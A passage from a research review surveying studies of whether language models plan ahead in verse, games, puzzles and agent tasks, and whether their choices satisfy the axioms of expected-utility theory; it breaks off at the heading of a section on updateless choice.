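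Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker planning when they gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that signal that a line is about to end became active, and attention then retrieved the required sound from the end of the first line.

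The researchers also suppressed the features for the original sound and amplified those for a different one. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but this did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the new sound still amplified, the models were just as likely to produce it after their original wording as after the changed wording.

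There were exceptions over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

Maar and colleagues are more favourable, concluding from tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights that implicit planning is universal in language models from 1 billion weights upward. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at the end of the first line of a couplet. This changed the rhyme about as reliably as the models normally rhymed. To test backward planning, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply a new final word.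 In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance.

An above-chance result meets a lower standard than Hanna and Ameisen's, and shared subject matter may explain part of the result. A first line that ends in "wing" is probably about birds, and a second line about birds may well end in "sing" without any plan. Subject matter is a less convincing explanation when an intervention changes the wording of the second line while the first stays the same. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering towards "light" produced "bathed in a golden light".

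### Where the rhyme is stored

If altering the information a model stores at the end of the first line changes the later rhyme, that does not prove the model planned the rhyme. The model could compute the rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming position, using the stored information about the first line's last word. Altering that information would still change the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished between the last word of a line of verse and the line break that follows it. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but in ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They then replaced the activations at one position with those from a line that ended differently, such as in "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the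 model switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Switches after a change at the last word | Switches after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break. Around the middle of its 62 layers, five attention heads copy this information to the line break from the word before it. Changing only what these heads carried made the model switch rhymes in 57% of cases, while replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer did so in 63%. These estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each.

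The other models depended on the rhyme word itself, which fits the late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. The result also weakens Maar and colleagues' evidence for forward planning. According to Ma and Rui, most models in that study responded to steering at the last word, where steering could simply change which sound the model later looks up.

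Ordinary training may put little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake does not affect the next prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Paths the model does not take

An ideal planner compares several possible futures. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in small transformers that they trained themselves. In one task, the network received the connections of a graph in random order and had to write a path from a start node to a goal. The researchers compressed groups of activations into discrete codes and measured the mutual information between pairs of codes,

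I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. They compared the activations before the network wrote anything with its state at each later token.

How far ahead this information reached depended on the task. When the network continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. In the path-finding task it stayed high, and on short paths the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network works backwards from the goal.

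Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy path, which shared no intermediate nodes. In short problems that the network solved, its early activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not take as about the decoy. The ratio fell to 1.45 for longer paths, on which the network was right only 60% of the time.

*Before the Choice* (2026) warns against treating such signals as proof of planning. A network's activations may contain an alternative because the network computed that alternative's consequences, or only because the activations encode how the environment is connected. Here, the network could have marked every node between the start and the goal without comparing routes, and it had no reason to compare them because both correct paths were equally good. The study measured correlations and did not change the activations to see whether the output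 would change.

### How much of the reasoning is settled in advance

If a model planned its whole chain of thought before writing it, its activations should reveal the conclusion early. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at each point in the text to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a model with 7 billion weights that they had trained on those tasks.

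In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. After the model counted the second-to-last digit in its chain of thought, the probe for the final answer was still at chance (51%). After the last digit, it rose to 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. The prompt contained the whole sequence, so a model that solved the problem in advance could have represented the answer much earlier.

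On questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probes beat chance from the first few tokens. But these predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave without written reasoning, so they look more like initial guesses than the result of a plan. The probes reliably predicted the length of the reasoning only when the length of the input determined it. Even a nonlinear probe can miss information, but these results are what we would expect given the limits of a single forward pass. If the model could work out the answer at the start, it would hardly need the chain of thought. The model may still carry out a search in the written steps.

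### Search trees in written reasoning

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined that possibility with four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers ran a tournament of 27 models in which every pair played four games. They had 9,696 complete reasoning traces from 14 of the models and used GPT-5 to convert each one into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned.

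The deepest line in a trace was 1.78 moves long on average, counting both players' moves. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated that they look four to six moves ahead, and further as they gain experience. The comparison is inexact because people's search trees had to be inferred from their moves.

Models that searched more also won more games. GPT-OSS-120B built larger search trees and won more often when it ran at a higher reasoning effort. The benefit seems to have come from breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. When Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, depth did not predict the win rate, although 14 models is a small sample for separating the effects of two correlated quantities.

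They then tested how the trees relate to the moves the models chose. A function h(s) scores a position s by counting patterns such as three pieces in an unblocked line, for both players. In the full-tree model, values pass up from the end of each line:

- V(s) = h(s) if the trace looks no further than s
- V(s) = maxₛ′ V(s′) if the language model moves next
- V(s) = minₛ′ V(s′) if the opponent moves next

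Here s′ ranges over the positions that the trace considers after s. The myopic model ignores everything after the first move and sets V(s) = h(s) for each position that move could produce. A third model mixes the two. If the opponent moves next, its value is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · minₛ′ V(s′)

with a maximum instead of a minimum on the language model's turns. It matches the myopic model when γ = 0 and the full-tree model when γ = 1. In all three, the predicted probability of a move is proportional to exp(V).

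Suppose a trace considers two moves with the following scores.

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 or −6 | 5 | −6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The myopic model favours A, and the full-tree model favours B because the opponent has a strong reply to A. The mixed model switches from A to B when γ exceeds 0.2.

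For every language model that Chen and colleagues fitted, the myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model. When only one of the two was right, it was the myopic model in 1,236 turns and the full-tree model in 512. The best value of γ was always close to zero. The myopic model also did better than a model that scored every legal move. A trace therefore helps determine which first moves the language model chooses between, but the positions deeper in the tree seem to add little.

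The "myopic" models still took the opponent into account. An unblocked line of three enemy pieces is bad because of what will happen next, so a score that penalizes it already includes some look-ahead. Models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

Uneven traces may also partly explain why the full-tree model fits poorly. If a language model examines several replies to its favourite move but dismisses the other moves in a sentence, taking the minimum over replies lowers only the favourite's score. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment that needs no scoring function. For three of the language models, they deleted parts of the trace, had the model choose again from what was left, and recorded how often its move changed.

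| Text deleted from the trace | Move changed: chosen move's branch | Move changed: largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the move itself restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The written reasoning therefore affects the choice, but nearly all its effect comes from paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences. Restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

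This is strong evidence that the models did not need the deeper text once the rest of the trace existed, but weaker evidence that it never mattered, because the deeper text may have influenced what the models wrote afterwards. For example, a later paragraph that calls a move safe might depend on an analysis that the researchers deleted.

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the short-sightedness. Attention may be poor at passing values up a search tree when its parts are scattered across a long text, or the models may have learned to look for obvious threats instead. Ignoring distant positions could also be sensible. If a model updates the board correctly 90% of the time, it will have the right board after four moves only about 66% of the time, so conclusions based on that board should count for less. The study covers only one game, and its search trees come only from models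 with public reasoning traces.

### Plans made without feedback

Errors in tracking the state can ruin a plan even when there is only one route. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the player only had to keep moving in one direction. The models had to write the complete list of moves without seeing the board again, and any error in the list's length counted as a failure.

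DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B all became much less accurate when the solution required more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to miscounting. If a model loses its place with probability p at each step, its chance of completing ℓ steps is

(1 − p)^ℓ

With p = 2%, the formula gives 60% for 25 moves, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. It does not explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at a length of about 50. In longer corridors, the models also often repeated the same step or thought until they ran out of tokens.

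The problem remained when the researchers let GPT-5-mini translate each puzzle into a formal language and pass it to a solver that finds the best plan. Only 7 of 320 runs produced syntax errors, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the solver solved the wrong puzzle. The preprint described the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on forward planning, but in the published version Monti and colleagues describe errors that accumulate and cannot be corrected when a model writes its answer in a single pass. The published description is better because a corridor tests counting far more than choosing between plans.

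*HeroBench* (2025) found a similar decline in a richer setting. Models had to plan a series of interdependent tasks in a virtual world without any feedback, and even the best reasoning models of the time could not reliably solve the hardest ones.

### Acting, observing and replanning

The latest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to official results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

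These results do not directly contradict the planning studies, because those studies used older or smaller models, and newer models may plan better. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did play in Chen and colleagues' tournament, but the proprietary models' complete reasoning was unavailable, so the search trees come only from open models.

Another possible explanation is that long tasks do not require long plans. An agent can take a step, observe the result and plan again. In the corridor puzzle, an agent that saw the board after every push could keep pushing until the box reached the goal, without having to count. A coding agent can run its code and read the error message instead of predicting every consequence of a change.

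*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) supports this explanation. Agents that revised their plans once, after exploring a website, completed substantially more of their subgoals. The revised plans suited the actual website better, even though they resembled human plans less closely. For plans written in ordinary language, the share of perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents in three simple games, including finding a node in a tree and crossing a grid with holes. The agents, mostly Qwen3 models with between 4 and 32 billion weights, received feedback after every action. They usually chose a good action at each step but often failed over a long run. Telling them the next step of an optimal plan consistently improved their results, so feedback had not made planning unnecessary. But the feedback was sparse. In the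 grid game, for example, it might confirm only that a move had succeeded, so the agent had to keep track of its own position.

Replanning also helps less when an early mistake is hard to undo. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by moving step by step through a network of linked facts. The agents, mostly based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, often began with a step that looked promising but led away from the answer, and they rarely recovered. All the strategies tested did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced a misleading one. Simulating a few steps ahead before each choice made the agents less likely to start badly and more likely to recover.

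Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent that chooses only by a score for the next action can do arbitrarily badly. Their proof places a large reward after the lower-scoring action and none after the other. But the proof allows scores that leave out future rewards. If the score equalled the expected value of everything that follows the action, picking the highest-scoring action would be optimal. Training can bring a score closer to that value, as it did for the chess networks that play well without search. An agent that seems to consider only the next step may therefore be using planning that took place during training.

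*Environments as Scaffold* (2026) provides some evidence that experience with feedback can have this effect. Agents trained in environments that gave more informative responses became more successful. The paper's analysis suggests that they had absorbed the information into their weights rather than merely relying on extra hints during a task.

Constant replanning is not always necessary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a comparison on well-defined problems that required calls to data tools. Agents that made a complete plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and used a third to a half as many tokens. The agents that planned ahead could still respond to surprises, so the comparison does not show that feedback is unnecessary.

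Feedback cannot fully explain the recent progress. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced its test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while the best models scored below 1%, even though they could also act, observe and try again. Later models must have learned to make better use of what they observed, to plan further ahead, or to recognize patterns from similar games in training. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, which suggests that the software around a model also matters. Scores alone cannot separate these causes. Repeating Chen and colleagues' deletion experiment on the newest models would help, but it requires complete reasoning traces, and the proprietary models in their tournament returned only summaries.

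## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

An agent that plans also has to rank the outcomes of its plans, and the ideal agent ranks them all by one utility function. Researchers can test whether an agent's choices fit such a function without looking inside the agent, and since 2025 several groups have tested language models this way. Large models rank very different outcomes consistently, but their rankings are less reliable when the options are close together or the wording changes. The one experiment that used preferred outcomes as incentives found no effect on the models' work.

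### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet four conditions, or axioms, chooses as if it maximized expected utility. The choices are between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. (A certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1.) For any lotteries L, M and N:

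- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p between 0 and 1 at which it is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into L and M, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two it prefers.

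If the axioms hold, there is a function u such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

E_L[u] ≥ E_M[u]

The proof constructs u from the agent's own choices. If the possible outcomes are $10, $20 and $30, it assigns $30 a utility of 1 and $10 a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a certain $20 and a 60% chance of $30 (otherwise $10), then u($20) = 0.6. By independence, this gamble can replace $20 wherever it occurs. An even chance of $20 or $30 is therefore as good as an 80% chance of $30 (otherwise $10), which matches its expected utility of 0.8. The same method reduces every lottery to a single number. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

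The theorem does not show that the agent calculates anything. A table that stored a suitable answer to every comparison would satisfy all four axioms. Passing tests of the axioms therefore shows only that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing a utility function.

Violations can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with the kayak, pays a dollar to exchange it for the parrot, another to exchange the parrot for the horse, and a third to get the kayak back. It has lost three dollars, and the trader can begin again. Economists call this a money pump. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence could refuse the first trade, so the pump works only on an agent that judges each offer separately.

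### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote about 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. In this model, each outcome's utility varies randomly from one judgment to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

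P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model chooses x 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure falls to 69%. The better the fitted means and variances predict the answers, the more the choices resemble those of an agent with a single, slightly noisy utility function.

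| What Mazeika and colleagues measured | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|
| How often three outcomes form a cycle | Falls, to below 1% in the largest |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on comparisons left out of the fit | Rises |
| Gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its outcomes | Shrinks |
| How often a free-text answer names the option with the highest fitted utility | Rises, to above 60% in the largest |

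A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. The largest models produce far fewer. But the list includes outcomes as different as a kayak and a global catastrophe, so any system that can tell good outcomes from bad will avoid many cycles.

The lottery test is more demanding than checking for cycles, because any ranking without cycles fits some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure how much better one outcome is than another by the gambles an agent accepts, while the Thurstonian model infers it from how consistently the agent chooses one over the other, so the two scales may differ. Mazeika and colleagues treated each lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as an outcome and compared its fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. They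 also tested events whose probabilities were not stated. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be a weighted average over the possible candidates. In both cases, the gap between the fitted utility and the average was smaller for more capable models.

Linear probes could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations, and did so better in larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that this information determines the models' choices. The free-text test, with questions such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, comes closer to ordinary behaviour. In this test, the largest models still passed over their highest-rated option up to 40% of the time.

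### Order, wording and forced answers

The fitted utilities imply some disturbing trade-offs. GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. These trade-offs would matter less if they depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

The order of the options affects some answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model answers "A" in both orders when it is indifferent and the format gives it no way to indicate this. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and the utility model then fits much better. A fixed bonus for the first position would produce the same pattern, because it would decide only close choices. On either interpretation, the average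 is a reasonable estimate of the preference, but it doesn't describe what the model does when it is given the options in only one order.

Mazeika and colleagues checked the effect of wording by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, changing the labels, and inserting the questions into long software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions. However, utilities over a long list can correlate strongly even if many neighbouring items swap order, and none of these changes altered which aspect of the choice the question emphasised.

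Changing what a description emphasizes can have a large effect on models' choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose "Option B" in 4.3% of trials when the description stressed the risk to the individual, and in 68.8% when it stressed cooperation. This is a single scenario, but no utility function over the outcomes alone can explain both figures.

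Similar problems arise when a model judges what somebody else wants. If it says a customer would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also say the customer would pay about $20 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the answers. Their result concerns a model's estimates of a person's preferences, which could be inconsistent even if the model's own preferences were consistent.

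### Small improvements that lose

A utility function fitted to one list of outcomes should also predict choices about slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each statement, they had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions, forming a "ladder" of seven steps. They kept 100 ladders whose order another model could reliably recover. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A better step should be chosen over any given outside statement at least as often as a worse one.

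When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with outside statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never fell.

| Model | Sequences that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
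| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but did not help GLM-4.5, and the largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than the medium-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with scale. Failures were concentrated in certain subjects. Among models answering without reasoning, 68% of sequences about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data.

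The measure is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence. If the six steps up a ladder failed independently, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that each step held about 92% of the time. A dip can also be consistent with the Thurstonian model. If an outcome's mean utility is 1 higher than its rival's and their variances add up to 1, it wins 84% of the time. A better version with a mean 1.2 higher than the same rival's wins only 80% of the time if the variances add up to 2. The preference clearly reverses only if the win rate drops from above 50% to below it.

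The measure can also be too lenient, because a model that always or never chooses the ladder's statement passes without responding to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates were unusually flat. Its choices showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of sequences with reasoning, compared with 77% for the average model. The ladders therefore show that a model's choices can fit well overall and still be locally inconsistent, but the pass rates don't reliably identify the most coherent model.

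### Preferences that do not motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out comparisons. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations, promising in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared the text written for a top-third outcome with the text written for a bottom-third one, without knowing which was which.

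| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, not dispreferred | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort, not the ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, not "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, not no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering preferred outcomes as a prize made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote, although they could clearly write better when the prompt asked them to. They wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so the prize did affect their writing in that case. That effect may come from training against helping with harm rather than from the models' individual rankings of outcomes.

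The experiment is evidence against treating the fitted function as the goal of everything the model does, because an expected-utility maximizer that could raise its chance of winning without giving up anything else it valued would try harder for an outcome it valued more. It doesn't show that the preferences are unreal, because an assistant trained to do every task as well as the user asks would write equally well for a good cause and a mediocre one.

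### Testing the axioms one by one

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom separately in *Sparks of Rationality*. For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the model declined to compare the options or changed its answer. For transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options, some of them moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and varied the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent agent should switch only once. For independence, they mixed the same lottery into both options and checked whether the preference changed.

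Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that did not, across families and sizes. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes violations as widespread but substantially reduced by extra reasoning tokens. However, the continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating expected values as instructed. In other tasks without that instruction, the reasoning models still tended to choose the option with the higher expected value.

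Other results fit expected utility less well. Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, and other reasoning models did much the same. People usually show the opposite gap, which makes them miss some trades. The models' gap is more dangerous because an agent that would sell a mug for $4 and buy it back for $6 loses $2 each time it does so, as in a money pump. Tak and colleagues asked for the prices separately and did not have the models trade, so a model might notice the problem when actually trading.

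A model's written reasoning does not always explain its choice, either. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. Telling a model to adopt a mood can also change its attitude to risk. Prompts to act even mildly afraid made some models refuse every gamble.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by writing a single token, without any reasoning first. A language model gives each possible token i a score uᵢ, called a logit, and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. Economists use the same formula as a standard model of noisy choice, so Buchanan and Foster treat the logits as utilities. In open models,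 they could read the strength of a preference directly from the logits instead of inferring it from many choices.

All 12 models favoured portfolios with higher returns and lower risk after the researchers corrected for the order of the options. Their rankings were also mostly transitive, but other features of the menu affected them strongly. Each score in the table ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal.

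| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

The last column measures the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds of choosing one portfolio over another to stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added to the menu. This condition is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, which can determine the outcome of a close choice but matters little if one portfolio was already almost certain to be chosen.

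These scores partly reflect how decisive a model is. The last two columns depend on differences between logits, so doubling all of a model's logits would lower its scores without changing its ranking of the options or its relative biases. Llama 3.1 has the highest scores in both columns and also responds most weakly to differences in return.

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to the choices:

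V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation, and a positive β means aversion to risk. The estimates of β were positive for every model and ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114, which is a wide enough range to change decisions. Given a choice between a safe portfolio with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation and a risky one with 12% and 35%, a model with β below about 0.0056 should choose the risky portfolio, and one with a higher β should choose the safe one. In contrast, Qwen3-4B was nearly neutral towards risk in Tak and colleagues' gambles when it could reason. The tasks differ too much to show whether reasoning or context explains the difference, but a utility function estimated in one setting may not carry over to another.

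### Tests that need no right answer

Axioms about all possible lotteries are hard to check with a finite number of questions. For example, no finite set of choices can, strictly speaking, violate continuity. Andrews therefore proposes theorems designed for finite data. This is a method for evaluation and training, not a new experiment on language models.

One of these theorems, by the economist Sydney Afriat, concerns purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and a model spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. Later, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and it spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so the two purchases reveal contradictory preferences. No utility function that always rises with more food could produce both choices. Afriat proved that some such function fits a set of purchases if and only if they contain no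 contradiction of this kind, including contradictions that run through a chain of baskets.

An efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. In this example the index is 0.8, because neither choice would reveal a preference for one basket over the other if the budgets were below $8. Andrews cites an experiment by Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, better than people did in comparable experiments. That experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model's choices had few opportunities to contradict each other. Language models can answer far more questions than human subjects can, so researchers could use more goods and prices.

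Because the theorem works in both directions, a model that passes has satisfied everything that utility maximization implies for those data. Developers could use violations as a penalty in training without deciding what the model should value. Andrews points out that the resulting utility function could still be terrible. Testing consistency within one assigned role at a time seems natural, since a model playing a cautious pensioner should choose differently from one playing a gambler. This makes the test fairer, but a model that passes it in every role might have a different utility function in each.

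### Errors over long tasks

An agent with a stable utility function might still fail to act on it over a long task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches this problem by splitting a model's errors into bias and variance. If a model attempts the same task many times and its errors are measured as squared distances from a target,

average error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. The study defines incoherence as variance divided by average error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has the same average squared error, all of it from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

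The share of models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. Greater size did not reliably reduce this share, and in several settings the share was higher in larger models. On this evidence, failures in long tasks are more likely to look like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

But incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% although both kinds of error have shrunk. Bias is not evidence of a wrong goal, because a false belief can also produce the same mistake every time. A model's choices can also have no variance and still violate the axioms. If a model always prefers the kayak to the horse, the horse to the parrot, and the parrot to the kayak, it answers each question the same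 way every time, but no utility function fits its choices.

### One decision at a time

Camara's theorem also predicts that, under its assumptions, an agent whose choices are both consistent and tractable must choose as if it bracketed them, deciding each matter separately. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this on language models. Most of the experiments above could not have detected bracketing, because they gave the model one comparison at a time and never asked it to combine several.

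A test could look like this pair of decisions from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The first is between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second is between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. People who consider each pair separately tend to take the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. With the same odds, the two rejected options would give a larger gain of $250 or a smaller loss of $750.

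Language models have probably read about this example, so a test would need new problems. Researchers could adapt the design of *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, which gave people linked decisions about investments, sharing money with others, and shopping, and checked whether their choices were consistent with considering each part separately or all the parts together. The exams with a shared token budget are the closest evidence for language models so far. Models mostly worked through the questions in order, as a bracketing agent might, but they may instead have tried to plan the whole exam and done it badly.

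Gambles for money may be the wrong way to test whether a model brackets its decisions, meaning that it considers each one separately, if the model maximizes expected gains, as the reasoning models Tak and colleagues tested tended to do. Expected gains add up across decisions, so such a model would choose the same options whether it considered them separately or together. A test needs a goal that makes the best choice in one decision depend on the choices in the others, as in Camara's example of the two fruits.

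## Updateless choice and decisions involving copies

Making decisions separately is especially risky when they are effectively a single decision. An agent that can't remember whether it has already faced a choice has to treat it the same way each time, and copies of an AI model with the same prompt tend to choose alike. An updateless agent handles such cases by choosing the best policy in advance. Finding that policy is intractable in general, and reinforcement learning can move an agent away from it even in very small problems.

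### The absentminded driver

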